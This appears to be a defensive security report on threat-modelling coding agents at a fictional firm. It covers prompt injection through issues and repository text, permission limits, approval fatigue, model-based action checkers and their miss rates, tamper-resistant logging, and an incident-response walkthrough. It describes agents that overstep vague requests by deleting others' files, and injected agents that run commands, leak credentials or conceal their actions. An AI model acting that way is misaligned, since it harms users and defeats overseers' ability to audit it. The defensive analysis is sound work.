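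An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Marlow's laptop agents have all three. The firm could remove A by accepting text only from trusted authors, B by taking away logins and private data, or C by letting the agent produce only drafts. Meta also allows an agent to change which of the three it has during a session. For example, it might search the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens an internal system.

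The rule is easy to remember and catches many dangerous designs, but an agent with only two of the properties can still cause serious harm. Suppose Marlow's review agent handles only the public library and holds no secrets or private data. It reads outsiders' pull requests (A) and can approve changes that merge automatically (C). A malicious pull request could lead it to approve a vulnerability, which would reach the clinics' websites in the next release.

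Meta could reply that a library used by clinics is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. That reading is sensible, but it requires a team to judge property B by both what the agent can open and what its decisions can affect. A team that checks only for secrets would approve the design.

Meta says that the rule does not cover excessive privileges or the less serious results of injection, and supplements the principle of granting as little access as possible. GitHub likewise says that its own agents could flood a project with pointless issues even without access to secrets. Marlow can use the rule as a quick check on a new design, but still needs to work out the worst outcome for each agent.

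### The cost of tight limits

Developers may object that an agent with so few permissions is hardly worth having. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how restrictions affect performance by giving 12 coding agents 89 tasks, with three attempts at each. The agents worked first with full control of a disposable machine, then as an ordinary user, and finally under a strict policy with a network allowlist, mostly read-only files and no way to gain administrator rights.

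Every agent did worse under the strict policy. Success rates fell by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5), and the average cost per task rose by between 16 per cent (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 167 per cent (Grok 4.5). A business that looked only at success rates would have chosen Grok and missed the extra cost.

The policy made only seven of the 89 tasks impossible, which can explain at most 7.9 percentage points of any agent's loss. The researchers found a permitted solution to each of the other 82. Larger losses therefore came in large part from agents failing to find another way to do the work. These agents tended to run out of time or produce a wrong answer instead of stopping early.

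Davidovich and colleagues give separate figures for each policy for two of the agents:

| Agent | Full control | Ordinary user | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |

Losing administrator rights accounted for most or all of the drop in success for both agents. The network and file limits made little further difference to success but added to the cost. They would do more against the attacks on developers' machines described earlier. With three attempts per task, small differences could be due to chance.

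The test probably overstates how much the limits would hinder ordinary programming. The tasks came from a benchmark that gives agents free control of a machine, and nobody told the agents about the limits, so they had to discover each one by failing. A business can describe its limits in the instruction file and supply in advance the packages a project needs.

Overly strict limits can also make a business less safe. OpenAI warns that people may turn to tools with less oversight if controls obstruct legitimate work. Marlow can reduce this risk by setting limits for each task. An agent fixing a bug can't install new packages, but one updating dependencies can install them in a container with no logins. Developers also need to know why something was blocked. Copilot's firewall adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, which gives an administrator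 enough information to consider an exception.

### Permitted actions for the wrong reasons

Access limits cannot stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs. A review agent must be able to approve good code, so it can also approve bad code. This is why restricting tokens and tools did not stop the manipulated reviews in *GitInject*.

In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private repository, and text in the repository tells the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The business can block both actions with fixed rules, and it can let the agent propose changes without merging them. But the text could instead lead the agent to weaken a check in the same file that contains the bug. Fixed rules may not block that edit, because the agent needs permission to change the file, the edit contacts no outside address, and the tests may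 still pass.

Limits can stop such a change from taking effect immediately. Marlow can end automatic merging for outsiders' pull requests and have its agents submit their own work as drafts. Keeping a bad change out of the product then depends on a human reviewer noticing the problem.

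## Approving, recording and monitoring agent actions

If Marlow relies only on people noticing bad changes to keep them out of its product, it needs to know how often people notice them and have a plan for the ones they miss. Approval can prevent an action before it happens. A record shows afterwards what the agent did and what it had read. Detection means checking those records for signs of an attack while there is still time to limit the damage. Developers report relying heavily on approval, and few keep records.

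### What developers approve without looking closely

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. In August and September 2026, the researchers asked 203 developers who used coding agents how carefully they reviewed the code an agent wrote and, separately, how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review.

Overall, 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21 per cent) and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools (36 per cent). The higher share is a concern because outsiders' text often arrives through those services and stolen data can leave through them.

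Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving the agent's actions. Of the 105 who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines changed, less often approved four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without close review.

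Developers who knew about the risks were more likely to skip close review. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent (103 of 147) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent (20 of 46) of those who had not. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

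Sixty-three per cent of respondents required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 53 per cent restricted the agent's access. Only 20 per cent logged or audited what the agent did, though some of the others may work for companies that keep logs they don't know about.

The survey's participants volunteered through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, so they do not represent developers in general. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because they were completed suspiciously fast. The answers are self-reported and come from one point in time, so they cannot show whether hearing about incidents changes anyone's habits. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible. The researchers did not ask about allowlists, which approve some actions in advance, or measure whether any approved action caused harm.

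Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing or security work, explained 2.1 per cent. If Marlow leaves permissions to individuals, its exposure will depend more on which developer is using the agent than on how dangerous the task is. Wu and colleagues advise teams to agree on permissions.

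### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users use full automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run this way in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble.

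Watching an agent works well when it has misunderstood its task, but less well against an attack, because a command can send out a credential in under a second. People also mostly interrupt agents for reasons other than a suspected attack. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17 per cent).

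Users who get approval prompts nearly always accept them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of them. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone proves little. Anthropic also paid for a controlled test, in which a research firm gave 1,053 professional testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

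The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at Marlow, and Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval. I still expect real developers to miss many dangerous commands, because smaller studies suggest the same. Only three of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

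Even without fatigue, a user may not get enough information from a prompt to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it might name a setup script without showing what the script would do. A developer who approved the setup command in the 0DIN demonstration would likewise not have seen what it would do.

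For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn product designers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. A harness that learns from approvals given out of fatigue would turn a careless decision into a standing permission.

### Human checks in 21 products

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) catalogued the human checks in 21 agent products, using public documents up to April 2026. Fifteen products asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let people set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules. None asked users to label which data to trust, an idea popular with researchers.

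They found that no type of check offered both low effort and strong security. The table shows how this trade-off applies to the main ways of handling approval.

| Approach | Example | Effort | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each command | Claude Code's manual mode | Dozens of prompts for one task | People stop reading |
| Remember "always allow" | Copilot CLI's session-wide permissions | Falls with each click | Permissions grow and rarely shrink |
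| Ask only when an action would leave the sandbox | Codex | Occasional prompts | Relies on a correctly configured sandbox |
| Approve a whole plan | Devin | One document to read | The agent may read hostile text after approval |
| Skip approval | Cursor's Auto-Run mode | None | Nobody checks the action |

"Always allow" is a particular concern because its effects accumulate unnoticed. Wang and colleagues found only two products that supported narrowing permissions after they had grown, and none that showed users how far permissions had widened during a session. Marlow could clear the saved approvals on every laptop once a month, though this would lead to a few extra prompts afterwards.

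The study concludes that people are indispensable, partly because no product had adopted "intent anchoring", which automatically checks an agent's actions against what the user asked for. That evidence soon became outdated. OpenAI released a model-based check for Codex in April 2026, and since August a similar check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. The study also argues that a request often leaves out information that only the user has, and that a more capable model cannot supply it. This argument has held up better.

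### Approval by a second model

In automatic approval, a second model decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which reading files and editing the project need no check. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive tool output, where an attacker's text would usually be, or the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It flags doubtful actions in a quick first pass, then reasons about them in a slower second pass.

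If the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user. In an automated job with no user, it ends the run. A separate scanner looks for injections in the text the agent reads and adds a warning when it finds one.

Codex's version, Auto-review, checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Only three of the seven refusals ended with a question to the user.

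Both companies publish error rates. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested both products and Alibaba's Qwen Code in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*.

| Product and test | Bad actions the checker allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: 52 real actions that went beyond the request | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code: 1,000 simulated data thefts | 5.7% | Anthropic |
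| Claude Code: the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code: attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Anthropic |
| Codex: simulated actions that went beyond the request | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex: simulated prompt injections | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| All three products: actions outside limits the user had not stated | 54–93% | Yang and colleagues |
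| All three products: the same actions, with the limits stated | 8–26% | Yang and colleagues |

The rows are not directly comparable because each test used different actions. The 0.7 per cent figure covers injections meant to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The reviewer allowed 9.8 per cent when deletion and tampering were also included, though OpenAI considers most of the allowed cases minor.

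In the test with 1,053 people, the automatic checker did far better than the testers. It blocked 800 commands that they approved, and they refused only six that it allowed. Having a tired person review the commands the checker allowed would therefore have added very little.

The much higher miss rates in the independent study come from vague requests. In one example, a user asks for old experiment files to be deleted without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then tested the same actions with and without the missing limits. Miss rates were 67 to 92 per cent without the limits and 8 to 26 per cent with them, and adding the limits also led the checkers to block fewer legitimate actions. Stronger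 models did not reliably help.

These agents had overstepped without an attacker's help, and the samples were small, with only 24 such actions for Claude Code. The study does not report how many injected actions the checkers missed. It still suggests a simple precaution for Marlow, which is to state the limits of each task in the prompt. A checker has little reason to flag a new diagnostic package when the prompt is "Fix the unresolved errors", but a clear reason when it is "fix the errors in the calendar code, and do not install anything".

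Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time even without the checker, which left it almost nothing to block. The attacks had also been tuned on an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

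Willison agrees that automatic approval is better than constant prompts, but wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a package with instructions to fetch model files before running the tests, using a second package that steals data. Because the request looks like an ordinary part of the job, Willison doubts that any checker could recognise it as an attack. He would rather keep harmful tools and data away from the agent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

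Marlow can reasonably replace routine prompts on laptops with automatic approval. A person should still approve the few actions the firm cannot undo, such as publishing a release, and should see the proposed change as a diff.

### What to record

Ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but rarely why. To explain a text-borne attack, an investigator has to find the text that led to the action. Suppose Marlow starts logging its issue sorter before fixing it completely, while the sorter can still run commands, reach the whole internet and use the cache it shares with the publishing job. The table shows a useful record of one run.

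| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | An outsider opened issue 4127 at 02:10 | Shows who can start the agent |
| Text sources loaded | Issue 4127, closed issue 2950 and AGENTS.md, with a fingerprint of each | Narrows down the source of the instructions |
| Tool calls and results | A search for similar issues, then a shell command | Reconstructs the order of events |
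| Files read or changed | One settings file read; two cache entries written | Shows which secrets and jobs are at risk |
| Network destinations | GitHub, the model provider and an unfamiliar address | Shows where data may have gone |
| Identity | The shared build account and its token | Identifies the credentials to revoke |
| Approver | None; the workflow allows every command | Shows which rule let the action through |

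Agent products supply much of the data for this log. OpenAI says Codex can export users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP server use, and the network proxy's decisions to allow or block connections. Instruction files need extra care because the harness can load them without a tool call that would appear in the log. Marlow already computes fingerprints of those files before its review agent starts, so it can save the fingerprints with the log.

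A full log is sensitive because tool results can contain passwords and clinics' data. Marlow should remove known secrets before storing the log and limit who can read it. The log should also record whether a person, a second model or a saved "always allow" rule approved each action, because the remedy for a wrong approval depends on which of them gave it.

### An alert from the issue sorter

The sorter does the same small job thousands of times a year and normally contacts only GitHub and the model provider, so Marlow sets an alert for any other address. When the sorter contacts another address at 02:14, the on-call engineer opens the record.

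Issue 4127, which started the run, is a genuine bug report. But the sorter had searched for similar reports and opened issue 2950, which was closed five months earlier and contains hidden instructions. The shell command came immediately after that. An engineer who looked only at issue 4127 would have found nothing suspicious and might have dismissed the alert.

The engineer first disables the workflow and cancels any runs in progress. The publishing job has to stop too, because it uses the cache the sorter wrote to.

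The engineer next revokes every credential the run could have read, including the build account's token and the API key for the model, because stopping the agent does not cancel them. The engineer then confirms that the old credentials no longer work, a check that would have caught Cline's mistake with its npm token.

Before anyone deletes issue 2950, Marlow saves the stored text, the account name, the edit history, the cache entries and the job's output. It saves the text itself because a screenshot would miss the hidden instructions. Marlow then removes the issue from the public repository, since attack text left online can reach another agent months later. It keeps the saved copy somewhere no agent reads, because pasting it into an incident report in the repository would put the attack back where agents can read it.

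Finally, Marlow looks for other agents that read the text. A search of every log for the issue's number and fingerprint shows that the sorter had opened it in three earlier runs and done nothing unusual. The search cannot find paraphrases, so the engineer also lists everything the sorter wrote during the 02:10 run, including a comment that an agent on a developer's laptop read the next morning. Marlow checks that agent's later commands, memory notes and settings, and treats the laptop's logins as exposed if anything looks wrong.

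The publishing job can restart once Marlow has emptied the cache and compared any release made since 02:14 with its source code. If a malicious release went out, the clinics need to hear about it immediately.

### False alarms

Most alerts will be false alarms. The model provider may have moved to a new address, or a tool may have checked for updates. If this happens once in every 1,000 runs, Marlow will get 20 false alarms from its 20,000 runs a year. Even if Marlow attracted four attacks a year, as Gemini CLI did, and the sorter complied with 7 per cent of them, only about one alert in 70 would come from an attack.

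The rule is still worthwhile. If each alert takes half an hour to check, the firm spends ten hours a year for a chance to catch an attack before the next release. The same rule would be useless on laptops. The agents used by Marlow's developers open about 600,000 web pages a year, and if one in 100 came from a new address, the firm would get 6,000 alerts. People would soon dismiss them as quickly as they dismiss approval prompts.

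On laptops, Marlow can alert only on a combination of events, such as an agent reading a credential file and then contacting a new address. This produces fewer alerts but misses an attack that does both inside one script, which may appear in the agent's log as a single command. A network log and the computer's own security software can catch some of these attacks. They are also needed to detect attacks like Datadog's, which never involve the model.

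OpenAI uses an AI agent to sort such alerts. The agent compares the user's original request with the tool calls, approvals and results, and security staff review its analysis. Because the agent has to read the attacker's text, it belongs in the threat model too. Marlow could let it rank alerts and suggest explanations, but not close an alert or change a log.

### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

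An attacker who controls an agent has reason to erase the evidence. Anthropic lists disabling logs among the actions its checker should block, but the checker sometimes makes mistakes, so it is poor protection on its own for the logs that record them. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide, Codex by default keeps transcripts of its reviews in a folder on the user's machine. The sandbox normally prevents commands from writing there, but an agent running without a sandbox could change or delete the transcripts.

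Marlow should send each event to a separate system as it happens, since a copy made at the end of a session may come too late. The account that sends events should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them. The agent should not hold that account's credentials, or an attacker could add false entries. A gap in the log should also raise an alert, because an attacker who cannot change old entries may try to stop new ones.

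The harness and the network proxy should write the log, not the model. Participants in the public injection competition got agents to conceal their actions thousands of times. Investigators can use an agent's summary to decide where to look, but not as evidence of what happened.

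## Whether teams have updated their models, and why many have not

Businesses rarely publish their threat models, so nobody can check a sample to see how many cover coding agents. Security companies often suggest that few do. Netskope (2026), which sells newer security tools, writes that most organisations' tools date from a time when only humans took actions on their systems. Most teams probably have not updated their threat models, but the evidence is indirect, and several widely published figures measure something else.

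### The missing survey

No public survey seems to have measured whether security teams' threat models cover the text that agents read. A good one would ask when the team last changed its model, and whether it includes issues, documentation and tool output as ways for an attacker to direct an agent. The Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, NCSC (2025), noted that few researchers had studied where, how or how often software projects do even ordinary threat modelling.

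Vendors' surveys give a rough idea of how common threat modelling is. Security Compass' *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025) reports that fewer than half of respondents did formal threat modelling for every release, although more than three quarters called it a top priority. The respondents were security practitioners at medium and large software organisations, so small firms probably do less. A survey by ThreatModeler, which sells a threat-modelling platform, had a more skewed sample, in which 93.6 per cent of respondents already used a purchased platform. That can't be typical of software firms.

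A firm that models every release can still miss its coding agents, because an agent arrives as a program on a developer's laptop or a few lines in a workflow file, and neither counts as a release. Marlow's old document had this gap. The gap and the low base rate together are the best reason to think that most threat models are out of date, though this is an inference from indirect evidence.

### What surveys of AI security measure

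The closest thing to a direct measurement is a survey of how organisations secure AI, which Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu and describes in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (2026). The three kinds of AI asset least likely to have a dedicated security control were agents' identities, the software that connects models to tools, and "runtime AI data". Runtime AI data covers prompts, retrieved content and an agent's memory, which is nearly everything a coding agent reads.

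Respondents also most often named runtime data and agent identities as their main worries, so many of them know about the problem. A company without a dedicated control may still have an up-to-date threat model. Marlow's most valuable change was to take the command line away from its issue sorter, and a respondent might not count an ordinary permission change as a dedicated control. Most respondents relied on general-purpose security tools they already had, and some may have thought hard about agents before deciding those tools were enough.

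A survey by SandboxAQ, a security vendor, came closer to asking whether organisations had done a review. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports that 79 per cent of the organisations surveyed used AI in production, but only 28 per cent had done a full security assessment specific to AI. That was in July 2025, and the share with an assessment has probably grown since. An organisation that had assessed only a customer chatbot, and not a coding agent, would also have counted.

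Formal programmes for managing AI risk have barely spread in the past year. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 36 per cent of security practitioners worked at an organisation with one, up from 35 per cent in 2025. Of 57 senior security leaders who answered the same question, 50 per cent said they had one. Bromiley suggests that some programmes exist mainly on paper, or that the two groups mean different things by "formal". Either way, a survey of executives may make a company look better prepared than a survey of its engineers would.

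Figures about concern are even weaker evidence of whether teams have updated their threat models. In Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 92 per cent of security leaders were concerned about the effect of AI agents on security, and 37 per cent said their organisation had a formal AI policy. But a team that has just revised its threat model may be more worried than one that has never considered the matter, and a policy may only list which chatbots staff can use. Markovic's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026) reports a PwC survey in which attacks on AI systems were the cyber threat companies felt least ready for, so those companies have noticed the threat, but they may not have modelled it.

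Salt Security's *AI Coding Assistants and the New Security Challenge* (2026) focuses mainly on the code that AI coding tools write. Nine in ten security leaders had concerns about that code, and 38 per cent relied primarily on people to review it. A firm could review all the code its agents wrote and still be open to an attack in which the text of a stranger's issue leads an agent to run commands in the firm's build system.

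Georgian's *The Governance Gap* reports that 52 per cent of technical decision-makers in its enterprise group thought AI adoption was ahead of security. Human approval was the most common safeguard, at 75 per cent, while only 29 per cent used formal rules that software enforces automatically. This suggests that many firms rely on a control that often fails when people are tired, though a firm may know about this weakness and still choose the control.

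The table shows how much each of these surveys reveals about threat models for coding agents. The sample size for the Darktrace survey comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Question or subject | Publisher's interest | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeltser | Over 300 security professionals | Which AI assets have dedicated controls | Promotes a security framework and a catalogue of products | Moderate: includes the text agents read |
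| SandboxAQ, in BetaNews | Over 100 senior security leaders in the US and EU | Whether the organisation had done a full AI security assessment | Sells security products | Moderate to weak: old, and not specific to agents |
| SANS, in Bromiley | 536 IT and security professionals, plus 57 leaders | "How would you describe your organization's current approach to AI risk management?" | Sells training; a security vendor sponsored the survey | Weak: a programme may not cover coding agents |
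| Georgian | 252 technical decision-makers | "How would you describe the balance between AI adoption and AI security capabilities?" | Invests in technology companies | Weak: a general impression |
| Darktrace | Over 1,500 security and IT staff | Concern about agents; existence of an AI policy | Sells AI security products | Very weak |
| PwC, in Markovic | 3,934 business and technology leaders | Readiness for different threats | Sells security advice | Very weak |
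| Salt Security | 100 IT security leaders in the UK and US | Concerns about AI-generated code and how firms review it | Sells AI security products | None: a different risk |

Scans of real systems avoid the problems of self-reporting. The most relevant scan, by Khelifi and colleagues, found that few of GitHub's agentic workflows addressed injection, though some owners may have trusted the platform's default limits. Orca found that many organisations keep AI keys in insecure places, but this is less relevant because threat models covered stolen credentials long before coding agents existed. An exposed key therefore shows that a firm ignored its old model rather than that it failed to write a new one.

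There is also some evidence that teams have updated their models. StackHawk's *The 2026 State of AI-Era AppSec* (2026) reports that application security teams already consider prompt injection and data leakage when they test software. But StackHawk sells testing tools, and such teams mostly test the applications their company builds. A team could test its own chatbot for injection every week and never consider the coding agent that reads its bug reports.

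### Are documents still seen as harmless?

The simplest explanation for an old threat model is that its owners still think documentation is harmless unless a person acts on it. Not all security staff think this. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks and respond to them. The researchers had left prompt injection off their list of risks to discuss because they wanted to ask about consequences, not attack techniques, but participants kept bringing it up, and one warned that no reliable defence exists.

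Those participants all had experience with language models and were discussing tools for security work. Developers who install coding agents may know less. Some specialists may also misjudge which systems are exposed. One participant rated the risk high for models open to the public and lower for private ones. That makes sense for a chatbot, where the attacker has to type the prompt, but a private coding agent that reads public issues is exposed even if no outsider can chat with it. A team can therefore know about prompt injection, decide that its internal tools are safe, and not update its threat model.

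### Divided ownership

Several teams share responsibility for a coding agent. A developer installs it, a platform team writes the workflow and supplies its token, purchasing staff sign the contract, and the security team maintains the threat model. Each may assume that another team has checked what the agent reads. At Marlow, the people who set up the issue sorter had no reason to know that the publishing job used the same cache.

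Surveys suggest that this confusion is common. The security vendor HiddenLayer (2026) surveyed 250 IT and security leaders, and 73 per cent reported internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. In Zeltser's survey, the head of security or a central security team was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not decided who was accountable.

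Respondents in that last group were about twice as likely as those whose head of security was accountable to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. Zeltser reads this as a sign that many of these organisations have not yet made a deliberate decision. But the group was small, and a company might lack both an owner and controls because it has only just started using AI.

Giving someone the job of updating the risk model may not be enough. According to Bromiley, the share of security teams with a role in governing their company's AI rose from 68 to 76 per cent in a year, while the share with a formal programme hardly changed. One respondent said the role was to "draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore". An owner who can't refuse a token or delay a rollout can't change the system, even if they keep the document up to date.

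Managers may not notice when a threat model goes out of date. In Threat Modeling Connect's *State of Threat Modeling Report*, 52 per cent of respondents had no regular reporting on threat modelling to management. More than 60 organisations contributed to the research, according to Shostack + Friends' *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025*, and they belong to the part of the industry that cares most about threat modelling.

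### Tools that arrive before reviews

A developer can install a coding agent in minutes, before the security team knows anyone wants one. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), based on a survey of 113 heads of security, says generative AI entered companies faster than most security teams expected and left them responsible for decisions they had not made. In HiddenLayer's survey, 76 per cent of respondents called unapproved AI use a definite or probable problem, up from 61 per cent a year earlier.

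Competition adds to the pressure. An engineer told Thurner and colleagues that "the pressure to adopt is immense", and many other participants also described economic pressure. Most of them had serious doubts about the models' reliability but were willing to use them anyway.

Speed is a good explanation for a review that comes a few months late, but a weaker one for a firm that has used coding agents since 2024 and still has no review. The bigger difficulty for such a firm is that a review soon goes out of date. For example, when Claude Code removed its warning about a project's MCP servers, developers had a harder time seeing the consequences of trusting a folder, although the firm had changed nothing. A team that reviews a tool only when it buys it will miss changes like this.

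### Methods without suitable categories

In the Threat Modeling Connect survey, 88 per cent of respondents used STRIDE, which has no question that prompts an analyst to treat text as an instruction. Newer methods are presented as covering AI. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on a real system at one small firm.

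The researchers searched the academic literature in June 2025 and found 337 candidate papers. Screening left eight that described suitable methods, from which the researchers chose the three that best fitted systems built on language models. The firm's system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, then produces market reports. It passes outsiders' text to a model, though it is not a coding agent. The researchers drew a diagram of the system, followed each method's steps, and compared the resulting threats with OWASP's ten main risks for applications that use language models.

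| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption (excessive use of computing resources) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
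| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |

The tenth category concerns a kind of search database and did not apply to this system. The STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection, but the other two methods found it in all four processes the researchers analysed.

The gaps further down the table matter more for a coding agent. Excessive agency means giving a model more power than its task needs, as Marlow did when it let the issue sorter run commands. Improper output handling means acting on a model's output without enough checks, as Marlow's automatic merge rule does. A team that followed any of these methods exactly might identify the hostile text and still overlook the permission that makes it dangerous.

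This is one case, and the researchers decided which threats matched which category. They left a category blank when the match was unclear, which may make the methods look worse than they are. All three methods date from 2024. OWASP has since published its separate list for agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance has developed MAESTRO.

Seven members of the firm's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI on every measure, including the effort it would take to use regularly. It was the only one of the three with supporting software. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour, such as relying too much on a model's output. The seven had not used the methods themselves, so their ratings are first impressions.

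One participant called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", which suggests that some developers had not thought of text as dangerous, even though the security specialists in the other study had. The team said that templates, a short training session, clear ownership and a link to its existing work-tracking system would help it adopt a method. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found that the team lacked both the right category and a low-effort way to fit the analysis into an ordinary week.

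Missing categories can explain why a careful team overlooks the threat at first, but not why a team that has heard of it leaves its model unchanged. Most firms already combine STRIDE with parts of at least three other methods, so adding a question about text would not be a large change. Official guidance has also advised this kind of modelling since May 2026.

### Little feedback from incidents

People often revise a threat model after an attack, and most firms have never seen a text-borne one, though some may have missed it. In HiddenLayer's survey, 31 per cent of organisations did not know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the previous year. Few of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed kept the records that would reveal an attack. In addition, 53 per cent of HiddenLayer's respondents admitted having withheld a breach report for fear of a backlash, which deprives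 other companies of the warning.

Published cases are no longer scarce, however. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) compares two editions of OWASP's report on agent security. The 2025 edition described plausible threats, while the 2026 edition lists actual flaws, vendyour advisories and breach reports for nearly every category of risk. Coding agents account for most of the new attack data and for 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks.

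Surveys also report a surprising number of incidents, but their categories are too broad to show how often anyone attacks coding agents. In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), 15 per cent of respondents reported a security incident involving generative AI in the past year. Lakera, which sells AI security products, counted biased outputs as incidents. In the SANS survey, 42 per cent said they had observed or experienced adversarial attacks on AI models.

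A security team that follows the news therefore sees plenty of warnings, but they are about other companies. The most dramatic stories may also mislead. Help Net Security opens with a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use. The backdoored version was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in three hours. It was hostile code in a dependency, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the old threat model already covers it.

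### Convenience despite known risks

Some teams know about the risk and carry on because agents are useful. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, studied a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour. They interviewed 15 professional developers and watched participants use Gemini CLI for coding tasks that involved security. No participant included a security requirement in the first prompt, not even those who had just explained the relevant vulnerabilities in the interview. How long developers had used AI tools did not reliably predict how well they did.

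The study concerns whether the code an agent writes is secure, and did not test whether developers think about hostile text in the files the agent reads. The researchers also recruited participants through personal contacts and deliberate selection. The study is good evidence that people can know about a risk and forget it when they have a working tool in front of them, but only suggestive evidence about threat models. Wu and colleagues similarly found in a survey that greater concern about security was not associated with greater use of any safeguard.

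Habit can widen the gap without anyone weighing convenience against risk. A manager told Thurner and colleagues that a team might skip one review because the tool has worked well so far, then skip the next, until the model is making decisions that nobody chose to give it.

Bappy and colleagues blame the design of the tools and the way companies adopt them more than carelessness. Some participants had come up with their own precautions, such as restricting an agent's permissions, without guidance from their employer. These developers had a threat model of a kind, but they hadn't written it down, so a colleague who took over the project wouldn't have it.

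Choosing convenience can also be rational. Davidovich and colleagues found that strict limits made every agent they tested less successful. A manager may be right to accept some risk to avoid that loss, provided they know what the agent can access.

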